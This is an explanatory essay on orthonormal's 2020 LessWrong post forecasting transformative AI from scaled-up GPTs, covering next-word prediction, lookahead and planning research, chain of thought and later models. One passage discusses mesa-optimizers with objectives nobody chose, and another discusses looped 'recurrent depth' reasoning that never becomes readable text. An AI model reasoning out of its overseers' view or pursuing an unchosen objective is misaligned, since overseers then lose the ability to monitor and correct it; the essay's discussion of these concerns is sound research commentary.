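# orthonormal's "Developmental Stages of GPTs": a 2020 argument that scaled-up language models could become transformative AI

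## What the post claimed after GPT-3

In July 2020, a writer using the name orthonormal posted the essay "Developmental Stages of GPTs" on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people worry about the risks of advanced AI. GPTs ("generative pre-trained transformers") are OpenAI's language models, which are programs that produce text. The third, GPT-3, had appeared that May. Orthonormal argued that later and larger GPTs might change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and that researchers might need no fundamentally new idea to build them. This description of the essay is based on passages that other writers quoted.

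### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

A model like GPT-3 takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each word that could come next. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words.) During training, a program runs the model over a huge body of existing text, compares each prediction with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make that word more probable. The penalty for a prediction is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next word, so a probability of 1/2 gives a penalty of 1 bit and a probability of 1/1,024 gives 10 bits. Researchers call the average penalty the loss, and the goal of training is to reduce it. To generate text with the trained model, a program picks a word according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

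OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. Its samples could stay coherent for a page or more, but they also repeated themselves, changed subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water. Even on topics that the training text covered heavily, only about half of the samples were reasonable.

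A year later Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, took much the same design and made it far larger. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2, and learned from 570 gigabytes of text. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that training uses, went up as well: GPT-2 had taken tens of petaflop/s-days and GPT-3 took several thousand. (One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second, kept up for a day.)

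Before GPT-3, getting a language model to do a particular job well usually meant fine-tuning it, or training it further on thousands of labelled examples of that job. Brown and colleagues instead wrote the task into the text that the model had to continue, now known as the prompt. A prompt might hold only an instruction (zero-shot), one worked example (one-shot), or as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). The model's parameters stay fixed, so anything it gets from the examples comes from processing the prompt.

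On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, GPT-2 had scored 55 out of 100. GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples and 85 with several. On the trivia test TriviaQA, examples raised its accuracy from 64.3% to 71.2%, then the best result for any model answering without looking things up. It still struggled on some tests, including one on judging whether one statement follows from another.

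*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field, describes this ability to work from a few examples as "mostly absent" in GPT-2. OpenAI built no special mechanism for it into GPT-3. The researchers whose discussion appears in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) found it remarkable that a bigger model and more data were enough, and several expected much larger models to be even better at it.

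### "Zero more cognitive breakthroughs"

"Developmental Stages of GPTs" claimed that transformative AI might need "zero more cognitive breakthroughs" and that "basically, GPT-6 or GPT-7 might do it".

Read literally, the first phrase excludes only the need for new ideas about how to make a machine think. It allows any amount of engineering, such as faster chips, more text, and better ways of spreading one model over thousands of processors. The second phrase contains "might", so a disappointing GPT-7 would weaken the claim without strictly refuting it.

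A model's version number also doesn't determine its size. If each new version had brought a hundredfold increase in parameters, GPT-6 would have a million times as many as GPT-3, or more than 10¹⁷. But a company can give a model any number it likes, and a GPT-6 only modestly larger than GPT-3 would be a poor test of what a million-fold increase can do.

The essay defined transformative AI as "an AI capable of making an Industrial Revolution sized impact". At least one reader quantified this as a permanent rise in the growth rate of the world economy by a factor of three to ten. The essay's definition is looser. It depends on what the AI is capable of, and a model could have that capability for years before factories, hospitals and ministries reorganised around it.

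The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* instead defines transformative AI by its observed economic impact, with productivity growth as the main sign, because a fixed list of tasks may leave out the ones on which real-world impact depends. Orthonormal's definition is harder to check but easier to satisfy. A model that could do most office work but that hardly any firm used might meet it, but would certainly fail The Gradient's test.

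### The forecast about fiction

The essay also made a prediction about storytelling, which readers could check much sooner. It said that GPT-2 loses track of the plot, while GPT-3 follows the plot and has sensible things happen but "just can't plan its way to a satisfying resolution". orthonormal wrote, "I'd be somewhat surprised if GPT-4 shared that last problem." The passage gives no probability for this.

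There is decent evidence for the first of these steps. The sudden changes of topic and the underwater fires that OpenAI reported are examples of losing the plot. Brown and colleagues found that people had difficulty telling GPT-3's short news articles from ones by human journalists, which suggests that it could stay on a subject. But a news article doesn't need an ending that resolves what its beginning set up, and the usual tests of the time did not measure endings.

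In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), a long essay on GPT-3, Gwern, an independent writer who had spent months getting poems and parodies out of these models, makes the related complaint that nothing in the standard scores would have led anyone to expect such creative output. The stage that orthonormal assigned to GPT-3 was therefore based on a reader's impression, though it may well have been a good one. The stage's description doesn't specify how long the story should be, how many attempts the model gets, or who decides whether an ending is satisfying. Whether a good ending requires planning, in any strict sense, inside the model is a separate dispute.

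### Why stages would support a forecast

If abilities arrive in a regular sequence as models grow, then knowing which ones a model has, and which it only just lacks, gives some idea of what the next model will add. Without that order, a list of what GPT-3 could do in 2020 is little help in predicting what GPT-4 could do.

Gwern gives a reason to expect such a sequence. Training favors whatever lowers the loss, so a model first learns the regularities that are easy and frequent. A model that knows nothing has a loss of 8 bits per character of text. Learning how often each letter and space occurs lowers the loss to about 5 bits, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. It falls below 3 when the model learns which words tend to occur together. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense.

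From there the gains become tiny. Any reader would notice a model that confuses "he" and "she", but always getting the pronoun right saves less than 0.02 bits per character on average. The remaining errors are even rarer and depend on text further back. For example, a character might be alive in one sentence and dead ten sentences later, or a word might do nothing to move an essay towards its conclusion. People get down to about 0.7 bits per character, according to Gwern's figures.

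The fiction forecast fits this ladder quite well. Keeping a character alive helps hold a plot together. Steering the plot towards a conclusion draws on more of the preceding text and comes up less often, so it is a fair guess that a model learns to do it later. But the ladder doesn't specify how far apart the stages are, so it gives no reason why good endings should arrive with GPT-4 and not with GPT-5.

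It also describes a single model during training, whereas orthonormal compared finished models of different sizes. Later laboratory work on stages differs from the essay in the same way. *Stagewise development in neural networks* introduces 2024 research by Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, who reported that the ability to learn from a prompt emerges in distinct steps within a single training run. This makes it more plausible that networks develop in stages, but it doesn't show that each new GPT will reach the next stage.

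The word "developmental" suggests a comparison with children, which other people also made. In *All AI learning is tacit learning*, a parent compared a three-year-old's remarks with the output of a text generator derived from GPT-2 and found them eerily alike. The parent repeated the comparison with GPT-3 when the child was four, and both the child and the model had improved.

With a child, though, the prediction rests on the billions of children who have already grown up. Parents know the order of the milestones, roughly when each one comes, and what an adult is like. In July 2020 there had been only three GPTs, and nobody had seen a fully developed one. The comparison also works only if a single process of growth takes the learner to maturity, with nothing new required at the later stages. Orthonormal was trying to establish exactly that, so the analogy can illustrate the thesis but can't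 count as evidence for it.

Some abilities also appear with little warning. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion, and found fairly smooth improvement on most tasks. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a sceptical essay on the prospects of larger GPTs, points to abrupt improvements in addition, subtraction and a symbol substitution task. On two-digit addition with examples in the prompt, every model up to 6.7 billion parameters scored below 20%. The model with 13 billion got more than half right, and the full GPT-3 scored 100%. Someone who had seen only the six smallest models would have had little reason to predict that addition would be the next stage. Good endings might appear just as abruptly, or might fail to appear when a smooth trend suggests they should.

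### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern and orthonormal made different claims, though they wrote within months of each other and in much the same spirit. The scaling hypothesis, as Gwern states it, is that intelligence consists of simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience on an enormous scale. In its strong form, once researchers have a network design that keeps working as it grows, they need only train larger and larger versions, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied material. Gwern also describes a weak form, which he attributes to the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, in which scale helps but researchers still have to find the right algorithms one by one, roughly a module of the brain at a time.

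Orthonormal's argument belongs with the strong form because it needs no more breakthroughs, but it is narrower, since the strong form is about neural networks in general and orthonormal named only GPTs. On whether GPT is part of the route to general intelligence, Gwern answered, "Not the whole picture, but a big part." In the same essay, Gwern calls GPT-3's design obsolete and imagines successors that also learn from images and video, and that plan and act by reinforcement learning, in which a system improves through trial and reward. Someone could accept all of that and still doubt that a bigger text predictor would transform the economy.

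The two also differed in the outcomes they discussed. Gwern wrote about general intelligence and named no model that would reach it, saying only that progress depended on investment and growth in computing power, and that a hardware overhang (machines good enough for much stronger AI, which nobody was yet using that way) already existed. Orthonormal wrote about an economic effect and named two model versions that could bring it about.

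What Gwern did extrapolate was the loss. The formula, fitted to OpenAI's results, is

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048),

where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 used 3,640 of these, which gives a loss of about 1.73. A thousand times as much compute would give about 1.24. (These figures are per token, so they do not compare with the per-character figures above.) On what a model with a loss of 1.24 would be able to do, Gwern wrote "I don't know", and knew of nobody who did.

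The fiction forecast is orthonormal's attempt at a small part of that missing answer. If GPT-4 had been as bad at endings as GPT-3, orthonormal's stages would have been wrong even if the curve was exactly right. A curve that flattened soon after GPT-3 would have counted against both writers.

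## Does predicting the next word teach a model to plan?

A story's ending usually needs preparation to be good, sometimes from the first page. GPT-3 produced one token at a time and never went back to revise, so any preparation had to happen inside the model while it was still choosing earlier words. Researchers call this computation about later words lookahead. In September 2020 John Maxwell, another LessWrong writer, built on orthonormal's forecast and argued that ordinary training might produce lookahead, which might turn into a general ability to plan. Several people on the site disagreed, for different reasons.

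### Maxwell's argument

Maxwell started from beam search, a procedure for generating text. A program that always takes the most probable next word can get stuck. In Maxwell's example, a rhyming poem about cheese has a line that starts "Cheddar is". The obvious next word is "orange", but hardly anything rhymes with it. Beam search extends several candidate continuations at once, scores each by multiplying the probabilities of its words, and keeps the few with the highest scores to extend further. The search would show that "marigold" leads to many plausible next lines and "orange" to very few.

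Maxwell claimed that training pushes a model towards doing something like beam search internally, whereas people normally run beam search from outside, on a finished model. If the poem in the training text does say "marigold", a model that searched this way would give that word a higher probability, and training adjusts the parameters to make the correct word more probable. Maxwell also thought that the transformer, the network design behind GPTs, was unusually well suited to this kind of search. A transformer can do only a limited number of steps in sequence for each token, but a great deal in parallel, and beam search needs few sequential steps.

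On this view, the danger is that a model could reuse the lookahead it developed on poems for other problems in the training text, such as finding a win for black in six moves in chess. A trained model that itself searches for ways to meet some objective is called a mesa-optimizer, and nobody would have chosen its objective or decided where it searched. Maxwell wasn't confident that this would happen, because it might be easier for a model just to learn which words are easy to rhyme.

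### Why text might be like the weather

The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist thought that lookahead would help a language model very little. Even the best possible weather forecast gets worse quickly with each extra day, and nostalgebraist expected the same of text prediction. A predictor that is extremely good over a short stretch of text would do little better than guessing over a stretch a few times as long.

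Text is hard to predict partly because people write to tell readers things they couldn't have worked out for themselves. The model's only evidence about who wrote a passage, and for whom, is also the text itself, and even a byline could be false. Search helps in chess because there are good moves to find, but a language model has to predict what one unknown author wrote next, which might include a typo or a change of subject. The continuations it explored would soon have nothing to do with the real one.

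Practical experience with beam search gave this some support. Others in the discussion pointed out that it works well for translation, where the output is short and more or less right or wrong, but tends to make GPT models repeat themselves in open-ended writing. However, beam search looks for probable text from outside the model, and the model itself could still benefit from some lookahead when estimating a single next word.

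### Choosing between "a" and "an"

A user named capybaralet made a more mathematical objection, which a small example can illustrate. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word is likely to be "a" or "an", and the right choice depends on the noun after it. The probabilities below are made up.

| Continuation | True probability | Flawed model's probability |
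|---|---|---|
| an accountant | 36% | 22.5% |
| an auditor | 4% | 2.5% |
| a bookkeeper | 20% | 25% |
| a clerk | 15% | 18.75% |
| a treasurer | 15% | 18.75% |
| a cashier | 10% | 12.5% |

The true probability of "an" is the total probability of the nouns that require it, 36% + 4% = 40%, which leaves 60% for "a". A program that takes the most likely word each time will therefore write "a" and then "bookkeeper", a phrase with a probability of only 20%. Beam search with two candidates keeps both articles for one more step and finds "an accountant", at 36%.

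But training teaches a model to predict the probability of the next word, rather than to find the likeliest phrase. An ideal predictor gives "an" 40%, and capybaralet's point was that this number already reflects everything that can be known about the coming noun. Adding beam search would make the prediction worse here. The two phrases it keeps have probabilities of 36% and 20%, so weighting the articles by them would give "an" 36/56, or 64%.

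Maxwell replied that real models are imperfect. Suppose a model gives "an" only 25%, because "a" is far more common in English, but predicts the nouns correctly once it has the article. Its two most likely phrases are "a bookkeeper" at 25% and "an accountant" at 22.5%, so beam search gives "an" 47%. Averaging that with the original 25% gives 36%, which is much closer to the true probability. This reduces the average penalty on this word from 1.05 bits to 0.98, where the lowest possible is 0.97.

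So lookahead can help only if the predictor is flawed. But nostalgebraist thought that a search would use many parameters for a small benefit, and saw no reason to expect training to split the job between a predictor and a separate search that improves on its predictions.

The example also doesn't require a mesa-optimizer. A model could have learned that "an" often follows sentences like this about financial records. Or the sentence could activate something that represents "accountant", which then raises the probability of "an". Neither mechanism involves generating alternatives, scoring them against an objective and picking the best.

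The commenter who brought up "a" and "an" in the 2020 discussion held roughly this view. The commenter thought GPT-3 already did lookahead in effect, by using concepts that extend over many words, such as the rhythm of a sentence, a half-finished idiom, or a story heading for a sad ending. Maxwell classed these as learned heuristics, which worried him less because a model can't easily apply them to an unfamiliar problem. The commenter wasn't reassured, since transformers weigh several possibilities in parallel in every domain they learn.

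The remaining disagreement is fairly concrete. If training produces a general planner, the model should use the same machinery for unrelated tasks instead of separate heuristics for each one.

### Looking inside the models

In 2020, nobody could tell much about whether a model plans by looking inside it. Researchers now have two main methods, both of which use the hidden state, the long list of numbers that each layer of a network computes at each token. They can train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict something about later text from those numbers. They can also change the numbers and see whether the output changes. Only the second method shows that the model uses the information.

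A probe's success is easy to over-interpret. *Before the Choice* (2026) lists three reasons why a hidden state might reveal valid alternative continuations. Only one resembles a search: the model may have worked out the consequences of each alternative. The hidden state may instead encode how things in the situation relate to each other, or the probe itself may have learned to reconstruct the alternatives.

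There is good evidence that models look ahead when choosing between "a" and "an". Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied three models with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters. They found a direction in the models' representations of words that separates words starting with a vowel sound from the rest. It also correctly sorted nearly all of the words whose first letter doesn't match their first sound, such as "hour" and "university", so it tracks sound and not just spelling.

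Kim and Lee then trained a map from the hidden state just before the article to the word after it. In late layers, the actual word was among the map's top five predictions about 90% of the time. When they shifted the hidden state along the matching sound direction, the model's preferred article flipped in up to 84–90% of cases, depending on the model. These figures somewhat overstate the models' performance, because Kim and Lee kept only examples where the model's top prediction was correct for both the article and the following word.

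Writing a rhyme requires looking further ahead. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, the first line of a couplet, about a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line ended in "starving rabbit". Representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the line ended in "a powerful habit" and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. In another test they injected the representation of an unrelated word at the line break in 25 poems, and the model ended its line on that word 70% of the time.

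This is the clearest case so far of a language model choosing a word in advance and writing towards it. But the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the evidence is also limited to a few persuasive examples from a closed model, so outsiders can't reproduce it.

### Does planning grow with model size?

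Based on orthonormal's stages, we would expect predicting the next word to teach a model to plan. Hanna and Ameisen tested this on five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. They define a model as planning when its internal representation of a later word both causes it to produce that word (forward planning) and shapes the words in between so that they lead up to it (backward planning).

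On sentences like the one about financial records, the two smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. The medium-sized models were in between. Hanna and Ameisen found that these models already had representations of words like "accountant", but that the representations were too weak to determine the choice between "a" and "an". Multiplying them by five made the models much more likely to choose "an".

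The models did less well on couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme representation at the end of the first line, the larger models often switched to the new rhyme, so they had a target. But they mostly didn't prepare for it, since the words before the new rhyme led up to it no better than the original words had.

Other groups disagree about how small a model can be and still plan:

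- Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. It also found a rhyme ("a crunchy habit"), but they found no sign that it had settled on the word beforehand. On short programming tasks the same model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised.
- Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters and found some planning in all of them. It was stronger in larger models and in those with extra training to follow instructions.

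Much of this conflict probably comes from differences between the tests. Nainani and colleagues looked for a representation of one particular future word, and required that suppressing it change the next word, at least one word in between and the planned word itself. Maar and colleagues looked for a family of rhymes. They steered a model towards a rhyme such as "-ight", then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and checked whether the model still tended to fill the gap with an "-ight" word. A model can pass that test with only a vague idea of how the line will end.

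Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme in the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models they tested, and that this signal grew with size in all three families. They also replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. This switched Gemma-3-27B's output to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. It had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models still relied on the last word of the first line. The Llama model has more than twice as many parameters as the Gemma model, so something besides size must matter, perhaps a detail of design or training.

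The same paper has the best direct test of the weather argument. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict later words in ordinary text, and accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies. They did far better in couplets, where the rhyme came an average of about eight tokens after the line break. nostalgebraist seems to have been right about ordinary prose, at least as far as these fairly simple probes can detect. Maxwell's rhyming poem was a favorable special case because the form fixes part of what comes later.

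*LightMTP* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained models to predict several future tokens, not just the next one. At the scale they tested, pushing this far enough made next-word prediction worse. For small models, this result fits nostalgebraist's doubt that lookahead would be worthwhile, though larger models might have capacity to spare.

The evidence is mostly against these models having a general planner. Maar and colleagues traced rhyming and question answering to different parts of the network, and Hanna and Ameisen concluded that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with the cases that are common and matter most to the loss. That looks much more like a collection of heuristics than like Maxwell's reusable search. However, nearly all of this work is on models with at most 70 billion parameters, less than half the size of GPT-3. Hanna and Ameisen also suspect that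 reinforcement learning puts more pressure on a model to plan, because the model then has to continue from its own earlier mistakes.

### Did the endings get better?

The ending of a story may be thousands of words away, much further than a rhyme, which is only a few. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured distance in events instead of words. Four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters wrote 500 stories each from the prompt "Write a long story". Another model then marked the main events, about 12 per story, and labelled each by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world.

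Probes could predict the type of event at least four events ahead better than base rates would. But much of what follows in a story can be predicted from the text so far. An unresolved quarrel, for example, makes a reconciliation or a break more likely. Jung and colleagues therefore compared the probes with predictors that saw only the text. The probes were clearly more accurate only for the next event. This result gives no evidence that the models had worked out anything about a distant ending beyond what the text already implied, although a better probe might find some.

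This evidence doesn't show whether the endings were any good. It is weaker than a proper test of orthonormal's forecast, in which someone would give GPT-3, GPT-4 and later models the same prompts for long stories and ask readers to judge the endings without knowing which model wrote each one.

*Fabula* (2026), which describes a writing tool built with professional writers, cites 2024 research in which writers complained that language models' endings were too moralistic and predictable. It also reports that newer models seem to write better. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) comes closest to measuring the problem, with a method that generates 100 possible endings at every sentence of a story and treats the story as tense if those endings are hard to predict. Stories by top models had the lowest tension of any collection tested because they gave things away too early. Judges using a scoring rubric still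 rated some of these stories above professional fiction, so a high quality score is weak evidence of a good ending.

Two studies of shorter texts similarly found model writing less surprising than human writing, but they disagree about coherence. In *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026), passages of about 250 words by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored higher than human ones for coherence (about 4.6 against 4.2) and lower for surprise (2.4 against 2.7). When people rated eight suspense openings, however, both differences were within the margin of error. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that human stories based on sequences of film images were less predictable and more cohesive than those by several models, including GPT-4o. Neither study tests how a long plot resolves.

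Whether orthonormal's forecast came true depends partly on what counts as a satisfying resolution. Later models seem to meet the standard if a story only needs a recognisable ending, though people now complain that the endings come too soon and are predictable. The evidence leans against the forecast if the ending has to satisfy a demanding reader, since top models were still giving their plots away in 2026. Even that is uncertain, because a story can satisfy readers without much tension, and many enjoy an ending they saw coming.

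## Is a larger model of the same design enough?

GPT-3's design might limit what any larger version could do, however much text and computing power went into training it. If transformative AI needs "zero more cognitive breakthroughs," in orthonormal's phrase, then no such limit can prevent larger versions of GPT-3 from reaching it. Other LessWrong writers suspected that there was such a limit. Steven Byrnes's *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, which was online by mid-September 2020, makes the most detailed case for one. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) It discusses GPT-N, meaning any later and larger model in GPT-3's line.

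Byrnes was so unsure of the piece that he nearly deleted it instead of posting it, and in 2023 he added a note warning readers not to assume he still agreed with most of it. But his objections are specific enough to check against later models.

### What a transformer might be unable to do

Byrnes argued that any network design does some kinds of computation efficiently and others very inefficiently. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, searches through possible moves because engineers programmed the search. A general-purpose network that had to learn the same search might run it a million times less efficiently, and a few years of faster chips wouldn't make up for that. Byrnes accepted that general methods with a lot of computing power usually beat methods built on human expertise, but that doesn't mean every general method will solve every problem given enough computing power.

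Orthonormal suspected that general intelligence requires searching through mental models for one that fits the evidence. For instance, a program can recognise a handwritten digit by modelling how people draw each of the ten digits and checking which one best explains the image. People seem to do something similar on a far larger scale, and they can keep searching, so someone who stares at a photo of a camouflaged animal for a minute may suddenly see it.

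Byrnes thought GPT-3 had learned to approximate this kind of search, and he expected the approximation to fall short in three ways. First, it would need far too many examples to learn a new concept. GPT-N could learn to use "quantum capacitance" from thousands of documents that mention it, but probably not from one good explanation, and it would be even less likely to invent the concept. Second, it would have a fixed number of layers, so it couldn't think for longer about a harder problem. Third, it might behave strangely in situations unlike its training data, though he was less sure of this.

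He didn't count GPT-3's lack of images or of a reward signal as a fundamental limitation. He thought OpenAI probably just hadn't got around to adding them yet.

### Getting round the layer limit

GPT-3 can do only a limited number of sequential steps per token because it has 96 layers, and each layer needs the output of the one below it.

Suppose the task is to start with 5, square it, keep the remainder after dividing by 97, and repeat. The first few results are 25, 43, 6, 36 and 35. If each squaring takes two layers, a 96-layer model can do 48 of them before it has to answer. Unless it has learned a shortcut, it can't compute the thousandth number.

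The model can instead write down each result. It outputs "25", a program adds that to the text, and the model runs again from the bottom layer with 25 in its input. Because the text stores the result between runs, the layers only have to do one squaring at a time. A thousand squarings take a thousand written numbers. Researchers call this written-out reasoning a chain of thought.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a general version of this. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems that very shallow circuits can solve, unless it writes out steps. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. In experiments, writing out the steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks such as repeated squaring, especially for models with few layers.

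The problems a transformer can solve depend on how many steps it can write out before answering. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that a model gains little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number can grow as a polynomial of the length, a transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that with no limit on steps, a transformer can imitate any computer program by using the tokens it writes to keep track of the program's state and memory.

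These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. Still, they remove the ceiling that Byrnes described, at least in principle. In practice, a model can now spend longer on a harder problem. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-5.4 lets users choose how much reasoning effort it puts into an answer.

A model can also get round the limit by running the same layers several times before producing each token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that such a looped transformer can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds. OpenAI used this method in part of GPT-6 Astra, according to Kahn's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (2026). Safety experts are alarmed because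 people can't read reasoning that never becomes text. OpenAI replied that it had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's. So looping has probably raised the limit only a little, and long deliberation still depends mainly on written text.

### Rewarding correct answers

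A model that can use written steps won't necessarily use them well. People often leave out their working, and a next-word predictor learns from what they wrote, mistakes included. nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, argued that prompting therefore tends to underestimate what a model can do. A mouse that can solve a maze will do so if there is food at the end. GPT-3's training offered no such reward for right answers. It rewarded only likely continuations, and a bad essay is likely to continue badly.

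Reasoning training puts food at the end of the maze. It is a form of reinforcement learning, and a simple version works like this:

1. The model gets a problem with an answer that a program can check, such as 17 × 24.
2. It writes, say, 16 separate attempts, each with its working.
3. The program finds that four of them end in 408, the correct answer.
4. Training adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in those four attempts more probable and the tokens in the other 12 less probable.

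Nobody has to write an example solution. If attempts that include a check of the arithmetic succeed more often, the model will check its arithmetic more often. In next-word prediction, the model learns from human-written text and is penalized at every token, whereas here it learns from its own text and the signal depends on whether the result is right. It can therefore learn methods that the human-written text rarely or never spelled out. But if all 16 attempts fail, there is nothing to reinforce, so the method needs a model that already succeeds some of the time.

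In the discussion under the 2021 essay, nostalgebraist compared human reasoning to a game between a "babbler", which produces plausible arguments, and a "critic", which rejects most of them. GPT-3 was nearly all babbler. When it wrote a bad step, that step became part of its input, and it tended to continue as if the step were correct. nostalgebraist doubted that transformers would learn to do both internally. Written reasoning lets a model alternate between the two, by trying an argument, rejecting it and trying again before it answers.

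### Interpolation and unfamiliar problems

*How I'm thinking about GPT-N* makes an objection that longer reasoning doesn't obviously solve. It argues that deep learning works mostly by interpolation, or filling in between examples, and so can't find rules that hold beyond them. Its example is a network that learns y = x² from a limited range of points, say from x = −2 to x = 2. A network that fits these points with short straight lines can be very accurate within that range, but beyond it the network just extends the last line. At x = 10, it predicts about 36, when the answer is 100.

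Science depends on rules that extend to new cases. Galileo found that a pendulum's swing time depends on its length and not its weight, which applies even to pendulums nobody has built yet. In "Developmental Stages of GPTs", orthonormal doubted that GPT-N could work out such a rule and apply it consistently. GPT-3 had scored only 35% on multiple-choice physics questions at about high-school level, where guessing gets 25%.

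In a known exception called grokking, small transformers learned arithmetic operations exactly and their accuracy jumped to 100%. The essay expected this to be rare. In one experiment, researchers trained another kind of network on more than a million examples of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The smallest version of the network could represent the rules but couldn't learn to predict even two steps ahead.

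The x² example is much less worrying for a model that can write, because the model doesn't need to store the whole curve in its parameters. It can write "multiply x by itself" and do the multiplication, or write a program to test several formulas against the data. It still has to find the right formula, but it can use many tokens to search for it.

Later results also go strongly against the forecast. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which consists of extremely hard mathematics problems. On ARC-AGI-3, which Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, describes as a mix of logic puzzles and generalisation, Astra scored 99.9%, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Practice on similar puzzles might explain some of that, but it can't so easily explain why Astra has helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics,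 since no text contained the solutions. If a new proof counts as interpolation between old proof techniques, then so does much of human mathematics, and being restricted to interpolation isn't much of a limit.

Byrnes's worry about strange failures has held up somewhat better. Afridi and colleagues list invented facts, sensitivity to the wording of prompts and uneven performance across subjects as problems that lasted from GPT-3 to GPT-5. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% also shows that a strong model can do very badly on an unfamiliar kind of test, though the gap closed within one version.

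His point about learning new concepts is harder to settle. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 doesn't learn from experience after its release. But GPT-4.1 can take in about a million tokens at a time, up from 2,048 for GPT-3, so a user can now put a whole textbook on quantum capacitance in the prompt. Byrnes agreed in 2020 that a model could adapt quickly to what it had just read, but thought this would take it only a couple of steps beyond familiar ideas. The mathematical results make that look too pessimistic. A separate question is whether one explanation in the training text can permanently teach a model a concept. Outsiders can't easily test this without knowing what else was in the text.

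### Does scale add new abilities?

nostalgebraist accepted much of the case for scaling. More compute would keep reducing the loss, and a perfect text predictor would have most human abilities, because it would have to be able to continue an advanced mathematics textbook or a debate between leading economists. The disagreement was about speed. If a model needs ten times as much compute to become noticeably smarter, scaling matters a great deal. If it needs 10¹⁰⁰ times as much, it doesn't matter at all.

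Most people who expected the faster rate did so because GPT-3 seemed much smarter than GPT-2. nostalgebraist wasn't so sure it was. A fine-tuned BERT-Large, an earlier model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3, did about as well on most of the tasks where OpenAI compared them. Examples in the prompt also might not teach GPT-3 much. A model can't learn French from 100 sentence pairs, but the pairs make it clear that the user wants a translation.

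On this view, scale mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. In one GPT-3 summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore is killed but is later alive in hospital. nostalgebraist predicted that GPT-4 would make such mistakes a little less often, and that larger models would remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning. nostalgebraist published the essay as an unfinished draft and by then no longer fully endorsed it.

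The prediction about reasoning was wrong. GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam before OpenAI had released any reasoning models, and Astra's mathematics goes far beyond that. But this doesn't refute the narrower claim about size, because Astra's training differed from GPT-3's in much more than scale.

The same essay challenges orthonormal's idea of stages. Children often go from not understanding something to understanding it fully, whereas nostalgebraist expected language models to improve gradually, for example from getting it right 10% of the time to 11%. OpenAI had described phases in how models answer questions about US presidents. Middle-sized models named George Washington as both the first president and the second, and only large ones got both right. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 models a list of presidents to continue and looked at their lower-ranked guesses. Small models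 often had the right name in their top ten even when their first guess was wrong, so the apparent stages came partly from counting only the first guess.

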